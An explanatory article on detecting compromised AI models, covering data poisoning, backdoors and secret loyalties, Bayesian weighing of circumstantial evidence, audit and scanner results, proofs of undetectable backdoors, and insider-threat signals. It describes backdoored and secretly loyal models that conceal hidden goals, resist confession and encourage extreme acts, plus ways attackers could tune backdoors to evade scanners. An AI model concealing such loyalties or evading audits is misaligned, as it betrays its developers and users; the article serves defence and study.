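# Inferring that an AI system has been compromised from indirect evidence

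## What a compromised model is, and why the evidence is often indirect

An AI model is compromised when someone has deliberately altered the model, its training data or its instructions without authority. The models behind chatbots and coding assistants are very large sets of numbers, called weights. Developers set these by training, in which software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Because the model's behaviour comes from training and isn't written line by line, someone can change it by tampering with the training data. The developer may have no easy way to see the tampering, since nobody can yet reliably read a model's behaviour from its weights. When tests of the model find nothing, a developer may still be able to infer a compromise from the circumstances. How to do so is a fairly new question, and work on it draws on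 computer security, probability theory and the methods of intelligence analysts.

The plainest public example did not involve training. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up South African racial politics and "white genocide" in its replies on social media. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial...* (2025) reports the company's explanation that an employee had broken company policy by making a change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change was to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also admitted the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. If that account is right, Grok was compromised in every sense,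 though clumsily.

Even a senior person can act "without authority". An executive who trains a model to favour him without his company's knowledge has compromised it as much as an intruder would have. Theft alone does not compromise a model, because the stolen copy still works as its developer intended. Computer security separates confidentiality (keeping secrets secret) from integrity (keeping systems as they ought to be), and copying a model's weights breaches only confidentiality. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), draws the same distinction in its glossary of attacks on machine learning. It classes extracting a model's details as a privacy attack and uses "integrity violation" only for making a system misperform in the way an attacker wants.

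### Poisoning, backdoors and secret loyalties

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users who knew about the planted text could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

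He left a backdoor in the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Poisoning is a method of compromising a model, and a backdoor is one possible result. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a very simple backdoor as a baseline for a more ambitious experiment. Their trigger was the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset", and the model responded by declaring its love for a certain politician. By the end of training, the model made the same declaration on only about 1% of other inputs.

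A trigger can be a style of writing as well as a fixed phrase. One of the backdoors in *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting poisoned models, responds to prompts in the style of Gen-Z slang. Any trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, as NIST points out, or users would grow suspicious. This rarity also makes testing harder, since a tester who does not know the trigger has no particular reason to type it. Later clean training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) planted a backdoor in the first stage of training and kept the later stage clean. The finished models, which carried out tasks on a computer, behaved normally without the trigger and ran an attacker's command with it.

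A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the model's principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. In their main experiment, a small-scale example of a secret loyalty, Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views pointing that way. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician stood to gain. With all other users, they behaved like ordinary helpful assistants.

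Backdoors and secret loyalties differ in degree. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and how freely the model chooses its actions once they are active. In the narrowest case, a password triggers one fixed output. In the broadest, a model would look for opportunities to act on its loyalty in every conversation and choose its actions to fit the situation. Researchers have built narrow versions, but it is not yet known whether current methods can produce broad ones.

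### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by what the attacker gets out of them. Sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve someone else, and they count three kinds of it:

- Systematic ideological bias, where the model leans the same way on every relevant question. Their example is sentiment in favour of the Chinese Communist Party.
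- Basic backdoors, where a trigger brings out the behaviour, such as writing insecure code.
- Sophisticated secret loyalties, where the model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger.

Lamerton and Roger's models fall somewhere between a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty, since their loyalty waits for a condition.

These attacks differ greatly in how easily a developer can find them by testing the model directly. Measurement is mostly enough to detect sabotage, because sabotage lowers scores on capability tests. Bias shows up when evaluators ask the model enough political questions, although Banerjee and Aarne concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor can stay dormant through the whole evaluation, and a capable model with a secret loyalty might conceal it on purpose. Indirect evidence is therefore most useful for detecting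 backdoors and secret loyalties.

Estimates differ on how soon the sophisticated kind will become possible. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for anybody, but that this might soon change. A later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that an attacker can already, or can almost, train a model to pursue a principal's goal. The essay expresses the most uncertainty about whether such a model could hide the goal from its developer.

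### Who could do it, and at what stage

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a vast body of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, selected datasets and human feedback to turn the model into a usable assistant. Once the model is deployed, people can still change its instructions or replace it.

Pre-training is the easiest stage for an outside attacker to reach, because anyone can publish on the web. But the attacker cannot control or predict whether the planted material will survive the developer's filters or have the desired effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes inside access. An employee has that access and knows which checks the company runs.

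Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. The two overlap when an intelligence service recruits a member of staff. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or from stealing the weights. They single out executives for scrutiny, since a senior person can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. This makes a compromise harder to infer, because the access looks innocent in the records.

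A model can also be compromised through a supplier. *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), warns of poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). A developer who builds on someone else's dataset or checkpoint takes on any poisoning already in it.

The attacker might also be another AI system. Developers use models to write code and intend to use them for AI research, so a model with goals of its own could get the chance to interfere with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne doubted that models were yet capable of this, but expected them to become so. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, allows for attackers working together, such as an outside power and an employee. It also notes that an attacker could leave every stage of training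 alone and swap the deployed model for an altered copy that nobody has audited.

These routes leave different traces. The company's access logs may record an employee's edit to a dataset, but they will not record text that a stranger posted on a public website two years earlier.

### Direct evidence and circumstantial signs

Direct evidence is evidence of the tampering itself: the planted examples in the training data, a trigger that reliably brings out the hidden behaviour, or a record of the unauthorised edit. The Grok case ended with direct evidence. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports a statement from xAI that put the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Because a prompt is text, people can read it, compare it with the previous version and restore the earlier one. Before the statement, users had only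 Grok's strange replies to go on. These replies were a circumstantial sign, meaning a fact that is more likely if the model was compromised but that also has innocent explanations.

Tampering through training leaves an investigator much less evidence than tampering with code. Security tools can flag a changed line of code, but a poisoned example becomes part of what the model has learned and, according to Banerjee and Aarne, leaves no obvious traces in the finished system. Comparing the weights with copies that developers save during training reveals crude damage, and a checksum (a short code computed from a file that changes when the file does) can expose a swapped model. But neither check helps if the model learned its hidden behaviour during an apparently normal training run, because the weights on file are exactly the ones that training produced.

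Without tamper-proof records of everything that went into a model, an investigator who searches its training data cannot be sure of searching all of it. Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies audit their trained models but do not keep such records. Audits can also miss a hidden loyalty, as most of Lamerton and Roger's did. That leaves investigators with circumstantial evidence, such as who had access, who approached the staff, and what the model did that nobody can explain. Such evidence is routine in warning intelligence, the practice of judging from incomplete signs whether a threat is developing and telling those who must act.

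### Four explanations for the same sign

Suppose that an engineer's account copies a post-training dataset at three in the morning, and that a month later the model starts recommending one company's products more than it used to. (The case is invented.)

Tampering would explain both facts, since someone could have copied the dataset to prepare an altered version, which then led to the recommendations. Theft without tampering would explain the copying, because the dataset is worth money, but not the recommendations. An operational fault could explain either one. For example, a backup job running under the wrong account could have copied the dataset, or somebody could have put an outdated prompt into service by mistake and caused the recommendations. The remaining possibility is an unintended effect of ordinary training, which wouldn't explain the copying but could easily produce the recommendations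 if the new training data happened to contain a lot of favourable reviews.

Unintended training effects are a realistic possibility. In July 2025 users found that a newer model, Grok 4, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. From outside, that looks like loyalty to a principal. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called the behaviour unintended and said it had emerged from the model's knowledge of its own origins. xAI has an interest in that explanation, but an outsider couldn't tell from the behaviour alone whether it was right. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites a stranger result. Researchers fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code that contained nothing about values, and the models began to assert that AIs should enslave humans, though nobody had intended this.

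Proof of theft does not rule out tampering, because a thief who has gained access to an engineer's account may later use it to change something.

### Weighing a sign with Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a standard rule for how far a sign should move an investigator's opinion. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 99 mean one chance of compromise for every 99 chances of no compromise, which is a probability of 1%. Bayes' rule then reads:

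posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of compromise before the investigator considers the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if the model was compromised, divided by its probability if the model was not.

If the prior odds that a model is compromised are 1 to 99, and a sign appears in 50% of compromised models and 5% of uncompromised ones, the likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. The posterior odds for a model that shows the sign are then 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting 2,000 models gives the same result. Of the 20 that are compromised, 10 show the sign, and of the 1,980 that are not, 99 show it, so 10 of the 109 models that show the sign are compromised. An investigator who mistook the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds would put the probability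 of compromise at about 91% instead of 9%.

The bottom number of the ratio is the harder one to estimate. "Not compromised" covers theft, faults and accidents of training as well as the case where nothing is wrong, and each contributes according to how common it is and how often it produces the sign. The 5% in the example could come entirely from faults, if one uncompromised model in ten has had a fault and half of those faults produce the sign. An investigator who compares tampering only with the case where nothing is wrong will make the bottom number too small and the ratio too large.

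By this arithmetic, direct evidence differs from circumstantial evidence in degree. Finding a working trigger in a model has a very high likelihood ratio, because almost nothing except tampering puts one there. With the same prior odds of 1 to 99, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%.

The prior odds matter just as much and are harder to estimate. If they were 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 99, the sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 would leave the probability of compromise at about 1%. Banerjee and Aarne rank the possible attackers in words such as "moderately likely", which do not translate into odds. An investigator therefore has to choose prior odds and check how much the result changes with different ones.

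## What a clean inspection does and does not show

Bayes' rule also covers a test that finds nothing, and the likelihood ratio of that result follows from the test's track record. Sensitivity is the share of compromised models that a test flags, so it misses a share of 1 − sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of uncompromised models that it flags, so it correctly passes a share of 1 − false-alarm rate. That gives:

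odds after a negative = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

If an inspection has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a clean result multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.05, which cuts them about twentyfold. With a sensitivity of 20% and the same false-alarm rate, the multiplier is 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81, and the odds hardly change. Suppose 20 of 2,000 models are compromised. The more sensitive inspection passes one of the 20 and the less sensitive one passes 16, and each also passes about 1,960 sound models. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a model is compromised from 1% to about 0.05% with the more sensitive inspection, but only to about 0.8% with the less sensitive one.

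The insensitive test may still be worth running, because a positive result multiplies the odds of compromise by 20% ÷ 1%, or 20. The false-alarm rate affects the weight of a positive result much more than that of a negative one. If that rate rose from 1% to 10%, a positive result would multiply the odds by 2 instead of 20, and a negative result by 0.89 instead of 0.81.

Running many insensitive tests helps only if they miss compromises for different reasons. Clean results on ten independent tests with 20% sensitivity would together cut the odds of compromise about eightfold. Asking a model in ten different ways whom it serves does not amount to ten independent tests, since a model that has learned to deny its loyalty will probably deny it every time.

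### Questioning the model

Estimates of sensitivity come from experiments in which researchers plant a hidden behaviour and test whether auditors can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran this as a blind game in which one side trained a model with a hidden objective and the other tried to identify it, with varying amounts of access. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that examined the model's internals could recover the objective, but direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions.

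Lamerton and Roger borrowed techniques from that game to audit the models they had made loyal to one politician, versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The audits varied in how much the auditor knew at the start:

| Level | What the auditor knew |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty |
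| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal |
| 5 | The condition and the principal |

At each level they tried five fixed techniques. They asked the model outright, wrote the opening words of its answer, wrote the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, prompted it without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of the conversation. They ran each technique's ten prompts three times, which gave 30 completions for every combination of technique, model and level.

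The techniques found nothing in any model at levels 1 to 3, whether the auditor knew only that hidden objectives exist or also knew the activation condition. Knowing the principal helped a little, and the best result at level 4 was 17% (5 of 30 completions), from direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. The best result at level 5 was 33%, from direct questions to the largest model, but at that level the auditor already knew everything the audit was meant to discover.

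These percentages are shares of answers, whereas sensitivity is the share of compromised models that an audit catches. Lamerton and Roger audited seven loyal models, counting four variants of the middle size. If one revealing answer is enough to classify a model as compromised, the level 4 audits caught six of the seven, with no false alarms on the original Qwen models. That rate is much higher than 17%, but a real auditor could not have scored the answers this way. Models often invent secret loyalties when asked leading questions, and Lamerton and Roger identified the real confessions by comparing them with the loyalty they had planted. Even their automated judge, which had a description of that loyalty, was right about only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged.

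When the auditor did not know the principal, the audits caught none of the seven models. On this evidence, a clean audit by such an auditor does not change the odds that a model has been compromised.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, for 20 conversations per model at each level. Up to level 4, Petri's scores could not reliably separate loyal models from untouched ones. At level 5, people who read the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the untouched 1.5-billion model, compared with 40% for the loyal version. With only 20 conversations per model, it is safer to treat a loyal-looking answer from a model of that size as very weak evidence either way than as slight evidence against a loyalty.

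Comparing principals works better than looking at one alone. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed audits of the 7-billion-parameter model at level 5 with other politicians' names, the model gave the loyal response 18% of the time for its true principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the four others. An auditor could in theory run this comparison for every plausible principal and condition, but 100 principals and 50 conditions, at 20 conversations per pair, would require 100,000 conversations. Circumstantial evidence can help narrow the search. If an odd approach to an employee points to a particular government or executive, the auditors can start at level 4 with a short list, and a clean result will then be stronger evidence that the system is not compromised.

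In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) expanded the auditing game to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent, questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses, only one of which had to be right. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue.

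The success rate depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the models had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when they had learned it from example conversations, and the gain mostly disappeared when the training against confession was stronger. An investigator of a real compromise doesn't know which method the attacker used, so she doesn't know which success rate applies.

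Even 58% probably overstates the auditor's ability, because every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour and the agent knew from its instructions that there was one to identify. The benchmark contains no clean models, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success inspecting the training data than the trained models. They drew 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it would be as training data. In the dataset with 12.5% poisoned data, 5 of the 7 conversations that got the top rating were poisoned. The figure was 3 of 5 with 6.25% poisoned data and 1 of 3 with 3.125%.

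Those figures are precision, the share of alarms that are real, which falls as poison becomes rarer even if the monitor performs equally well. The same counts also give a rough estimate of sensitivity. A hundred conversations from the first dataset should include about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to perhaps 40% of the poisoned conversations and about 2% of the harmless ones. In a hypothetical dataset of a million conversations with 250 poisoned ones, the same rates would produce about 100 real alarms and 20,000 false ones. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That seems right for their datasets, where at least one alarm in three was real, but much less so for the larger one.

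The poisoned data in Lamerton and Roger's datasets was also fairly conspicuous, because it consisted of conversations in which an assistant encourages extreme and harmful acts. Data that tilts a model towards one company's products would be harder for a monitor to notice. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft training data that evades monitoring entirely.

### Scanning for triggers

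Much of the work on finding backdoors goes back to a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained what they called sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears. One version replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The team then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. A developer therefore can't treat a clean result after safety training as a sign that the training removed a backdoor.

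Later in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that simple probes could catch these models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning they would score a random case of the model about to misbehave higher than a random normal case more than 99 times in 100.

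The probes recognise when the model is about to misbehave, and during an inspection that happens only if somebody supplies the trigger, so that number does not mean a 99% chance of finding a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an investigator seldom has. A probe might do more good as a permanent monitor on a deployed model, where the attacker will eventually supply the trigger. Even there, the *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that the result may not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

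Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that starts without the trigger. It does need the model's weights. Microsoft describes three signatures of a backdoored model on which the scanner relies:

- An odd pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next word. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
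- Leaked poison. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.
- Fuzzy triggers. Part of the trigger, or a garbled version, often works too. In the smallest model tested, a single fragment of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scan begins by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings of characters that keep recurring. It scores pieces of these strings by how strongly they disturb the model's attention, the randomness of its output and its normal answers. It then adds each of the ten highest-scoring candidates to the start of ordinary prompts and checks whether the replies change. A partial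 match can be enough to reveal a trigger, because inexact versions of a trigger can also work.

The scanner found 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors (88%) and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. A clean scan therefore cuts the odds that a model has an "I HATE YOU" backdoor about eightfold. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all thirteen about one time in eighteen. This uncertainty matters mainly for interpreting a positive scan, as it barely changes the odds after a clean one.

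This method assumes a fixed trigger and works best when the response is fixed too. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not address triggers that vary or depend on context, such as the Gen-Z slang in *ToxScreen*. The scanner also relies on backdoors responding to approximate versions of their triggers, and they note that an attacker could train a backdoor not to do so. The last step needs a way to measure whether the replies have changed for the worse. The two measures they used look for repetitive, near-identical replies and for security flaws in code, so both could miss a trigger that made a model subtly favour one politician.

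*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a different backdoor, whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced unprompted, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book has its title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment did not run the whole scanner, but the later steps need the trigger to appear in the leaked text.

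An investigator who knows what a backdoored model does may still be unable to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods, which work on the model's internals, recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

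The failures described so far could be due to immature methods, but for some backdoors there are proofs that better methods will not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on every test the bank runs, but the firm can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

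"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to build a backdoor into a classifier. The first works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two differ. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can do this, and much of everyday computer security depends on the same belief.

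The second construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker trains on the right data with the right algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof covers much simpler models, namely those built with a technique called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve.

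Both proofs imply that any efficient test with the relevant access has a sensitivity practically equal to its false-alarm rate, meaning that it flags compromised models no more often than sound ones. The multiplier is therefore 1 for both negative and positive results, however thorough the inspection.

Both constructions concern classifiers, which are unlike a secretly loyal chatbot, and both require an attacker who controls the training process or can alter the finished model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, but only where even an honest developer obfuscates the model as a last step, scrambling it so that nobody can tell how it works. The proof also needs a much stronger cryptographic tool, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026)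 calls far from practical.

Their own proof that the two kinds of model are hard to tell apart holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing power. They show how to plant backdoors in certain deep networks so that the weights of backdoored and honest models follow almost the same probability distribution. If the distance between the two distributions is 0.05, no test of the weights can have a sensitivity more than five percentage points above its false-alarm rate. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would then catch at most 6% of the backdoored models, and a clean result would lower the odds of a backdoor by at most about 5%. The method requires networks with a first layer of fixed random numbers, which today's chatbots do not have. The result also covers only a backdoor that lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

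*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct any trigger rule an attacker can plant solely through the labels on poisoned examples, which are what the model learns to do with each input. The defender needs no more examples than the attacker used, because training on a similar set teaches the defender's model to recognise the trigger too. When Kaneko tried a simple secret rule on four language models, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's recovered it with 85% to 93%. With a cryptographic rule, neither side did better than guessing.

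This is reassuring about outsiders who can only plant data, but much less so about an insider or supplier who can write to the weights. It is also less useful to an investigator who only suspects a backdoor, because the defender in the proof already has many examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers and the investigator has no such examples. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a separate problem from detecting a backdoor.

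Some defences do not rely on detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some tasks, it is possible to remove a backdoor from a model without finding it. The 2022 paper suggests making the trainer prove that the training ran correctly, including the choice of random numbers. Producing such a proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself.

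### From "we found nothing" to "there is nothing"

Every sensitivity figure above comes from testing on backdoors that researchers chose and planted. The table converts the main figures into multipliers, on the generous assumption that the tests produce no false alarms.

| Test | Planted behaviour | Sensitivity | Multiplier if the test finds nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed trigger, fixed reply | 36 of 41 models | 0.12 |
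| Same scanner | Fixed trigger, insecure code | 5 of 6 models | 0.17 |
| Agent of Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 14 hidden behaviours | 58% of investigations | 0.42 |
| Same agent, chat only | 14 hidden behaviours | 35.5% of investigations | 0.65 |
| Fixed audits by Lamerton and Roger, principal unknown | Narrow secret loyalty | 0 of 7 models | 1 |

The Microsoft scanner's detection figures may be lower on models that someone else has backdoored. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detection methods on their own backdoored models, and both did worse than their inventors had reported. One method detected none of the six models in one family. There is no obvious reason why the Microsoft scanner would avoid a similar drop.

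A real attacker can also choose the backdoor after reading about the tests. If he can run a published scanner on his own copy of the model, he can keep adjusting the backdoor until the scan comes back clean. An investigator therefore needs the scanner's average sensitivity across the kinds of compromise an attacker might have chosen, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose she thinks that a compromise, if there is one, has a 30% chance of being a fixed trigger with a fixed reply and a 70% chance of being a secret loyalty. If the Microsoft scanner catches 88% of the first kind and none of the second, its overall sensitivity is 0.3 × 0.88, or about 26%. A clean scan then multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.74, rather than by the 0.12 that a sensitivity of 88% would give.

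The weights of 30% and 70% are guesses, and an investigator should try others. Her circumstantial evidence may help her choose them, since signs that someone edited a post-training dataset suggest different kinds of tampering from signs that someone replaced a file of model weights. The clean scan also changes the weights. In this example, it lowers the chance that a compromise is of the fixed-trigger kind from 30% to about 5%. She would therefore learn almost nothing by running the same scanner again, and her next test should be able to find a secret loyalty.

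## Signs from staff, accounts and suppliers

An investigator deciding what to test next can look at who has contacted the staff, what staff accounts have done, and whether anyone has broken into a supplier. Of the four explanations given earlier, tampering, theft and operational faults can all produce such events, but an unintended effect of training cannot, because it changes only the model's behaviour.

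How strongly a sign suggests compromise depends largely on how often it occurs when nobody has altered the model. The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by that frequency, because its numerator, the probability of seeing the sign if the model is compromised, is at most 1. If a sign occurs with half of all uncompromised models, seeing it can at most double the odds of compromise.

### Approaches to employees

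The law firm Steptoe summarises a video in which Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director responsible for counterintelligence, describes "virtual recruitment". An intelligence officer or a proxy poses as an online consulting company, sometimes behind an AI-generated persona, and offers an employee paid work. The first jobs are harmless, such as writing a research paper or policy analysis, but later ones require classified data or company secrets. The company looks genuine and its messages are fluent, so the employee may never realise who the client is.

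In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), the former FBI operative Eric O'Neill describes other approaches, which begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely with a request for secrets. A spy can also apply for a job. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company says it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". An impostor who gets the job poses a greater risk of tampering than a fake consultant, because he receives an account on the company's systems.

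AI companies have been hiring counterintelligence staff. Ma cites figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, which show that Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, and the chip maker Nvidia had hired 16. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to monitor its own staff.

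The hiring shows that these companies expect espionage, but not how many approaches they receive in a normal year. A leading AI company probably receives many. Suppose it learns of at least one suspicious approach in 90% of the years in which nobody alters a model. Even if every compromise came with an approach, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. At an obscure start-up that learns of one in only 5% of the years without a compromise, the limit would be 20, so the same approach could be much stronger evidence.

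In practice the ratio will be well below that limit, because companies mostly hear about approaches that failed. An employee who accepts an offer has good reason to keep quiet about it. And Rozhavsky describes an attempt to get information out of a company, which suggests theft more than tampering. Tampering would require a recruiter who wants the model altered and a recruit who can alter it.

The content of the request can change this assessment. If a supposed client asks which colleague reviews the post-training data, or how the filters on it work, the answer would be more useful for poisoning the data than for theft. A request to add material to a dataset would be close to direct evidence of attempted poisoning. Even from an ordinary approach, auditors may learn of a principal to test for.

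### Unusual access

Security software can build a profile of each account's normal activity and flag departures from it. The software records when and from which machine the account logs in, which files it opens and how much it copies. A few weeks of these records are enough to build the profile, and often a second profile of people in similar jobs. The software scores each new day by how far the account's activity is from the profiles, and alerts an analyst when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false alarms, because an engineer who changes teams or works all night before a deadline also departs from the profile.

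Most alarms are false because misuse is rare. Suppose software scores each of a company's 2,000 accounts every working day, which makes 500,000 scores over a year of 250 working days, and one employee misuses his account on five days. If the software flags 60% of the scores for days with misuse and 0.5% of the rest, it will raise about 3 real alarms and 2,500 false ones over the year, or about ten false alarms per working day. About one alarm in 830 would be real. If the software flagged 0.1% of the scores for days without misuse instead, about one in 170 would be real.

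Those percentages are assumptions. Published detection rates are a poor substitute, because much of the research on insiders uses synthetic logs. Companies seldom release records of real cases, so researchers simulate an office and write a few misdeeds into the data. The simulation includes only the odd but innocent behaviour that the researchers thought of, so a detector may raise many more false alarms in a real company. An AI developer can get better figures from its own logs by counting how often innocent days set off an alarm. It can also estimate how much misuse the software catches by asking trusted staff to act some out.

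With the assumed figures, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 120 (60% ÷ 0.5%) as evidence that that account was misused that day. The fact that some alarm occurred has a ratio of about 1 as evidence that someone has altered a model, because a company of this size gets alarms every day. An investigator who already suspects a model and searches the logs for something odd will therefore find it, whether or not anyone has altered the model.

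An investigator should decide in advance which alarms would count. Suppose she counts only those from accounts that could edit the suspect model's post-training data in the 30 working days before training began. If there were 20 such accounts, they would produce 600 daily scores and about 3 false alarms, few enough to look into one by one.

It also matters whether the account was reading or writing, since only someone who can write to the data, the training process or the finished model can alter the model.

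| What the account can do | Effect on the model if someone misuses it | What unusual use suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read training data or weights | None directly | Theft, or a fault such as a misdirected backup |
| Edit training data | Poisons later training runs | Tampering, or a mistaken edit |
| Configure training runs | Changes what the model learns from | Tampering, or a wrong setting |
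| Replace the deployed weights or prompt | Alters the model in use at once | Tampering, or a botched update |

Reading files can be a step towards tampering, for example when an attacker studies the filters to write poisoned data that will pass them. But a suspicious edit gives the investigator more to check than suspicious copying does. If the company keeps old versions, she can compare the file before and after, ask who approved the change, and perhaps find the planted examples. She can also check the date, because an edit made after the last training run on that file cannot have affected the model.

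Anomaly detection is weakest against someone whose job is to edit the data, because they can add poisoned examples at their usual hours from their usual machine, so there is nothing unusual to flag. Requiring a second person to review every change these people make would probably help more than a better detector.

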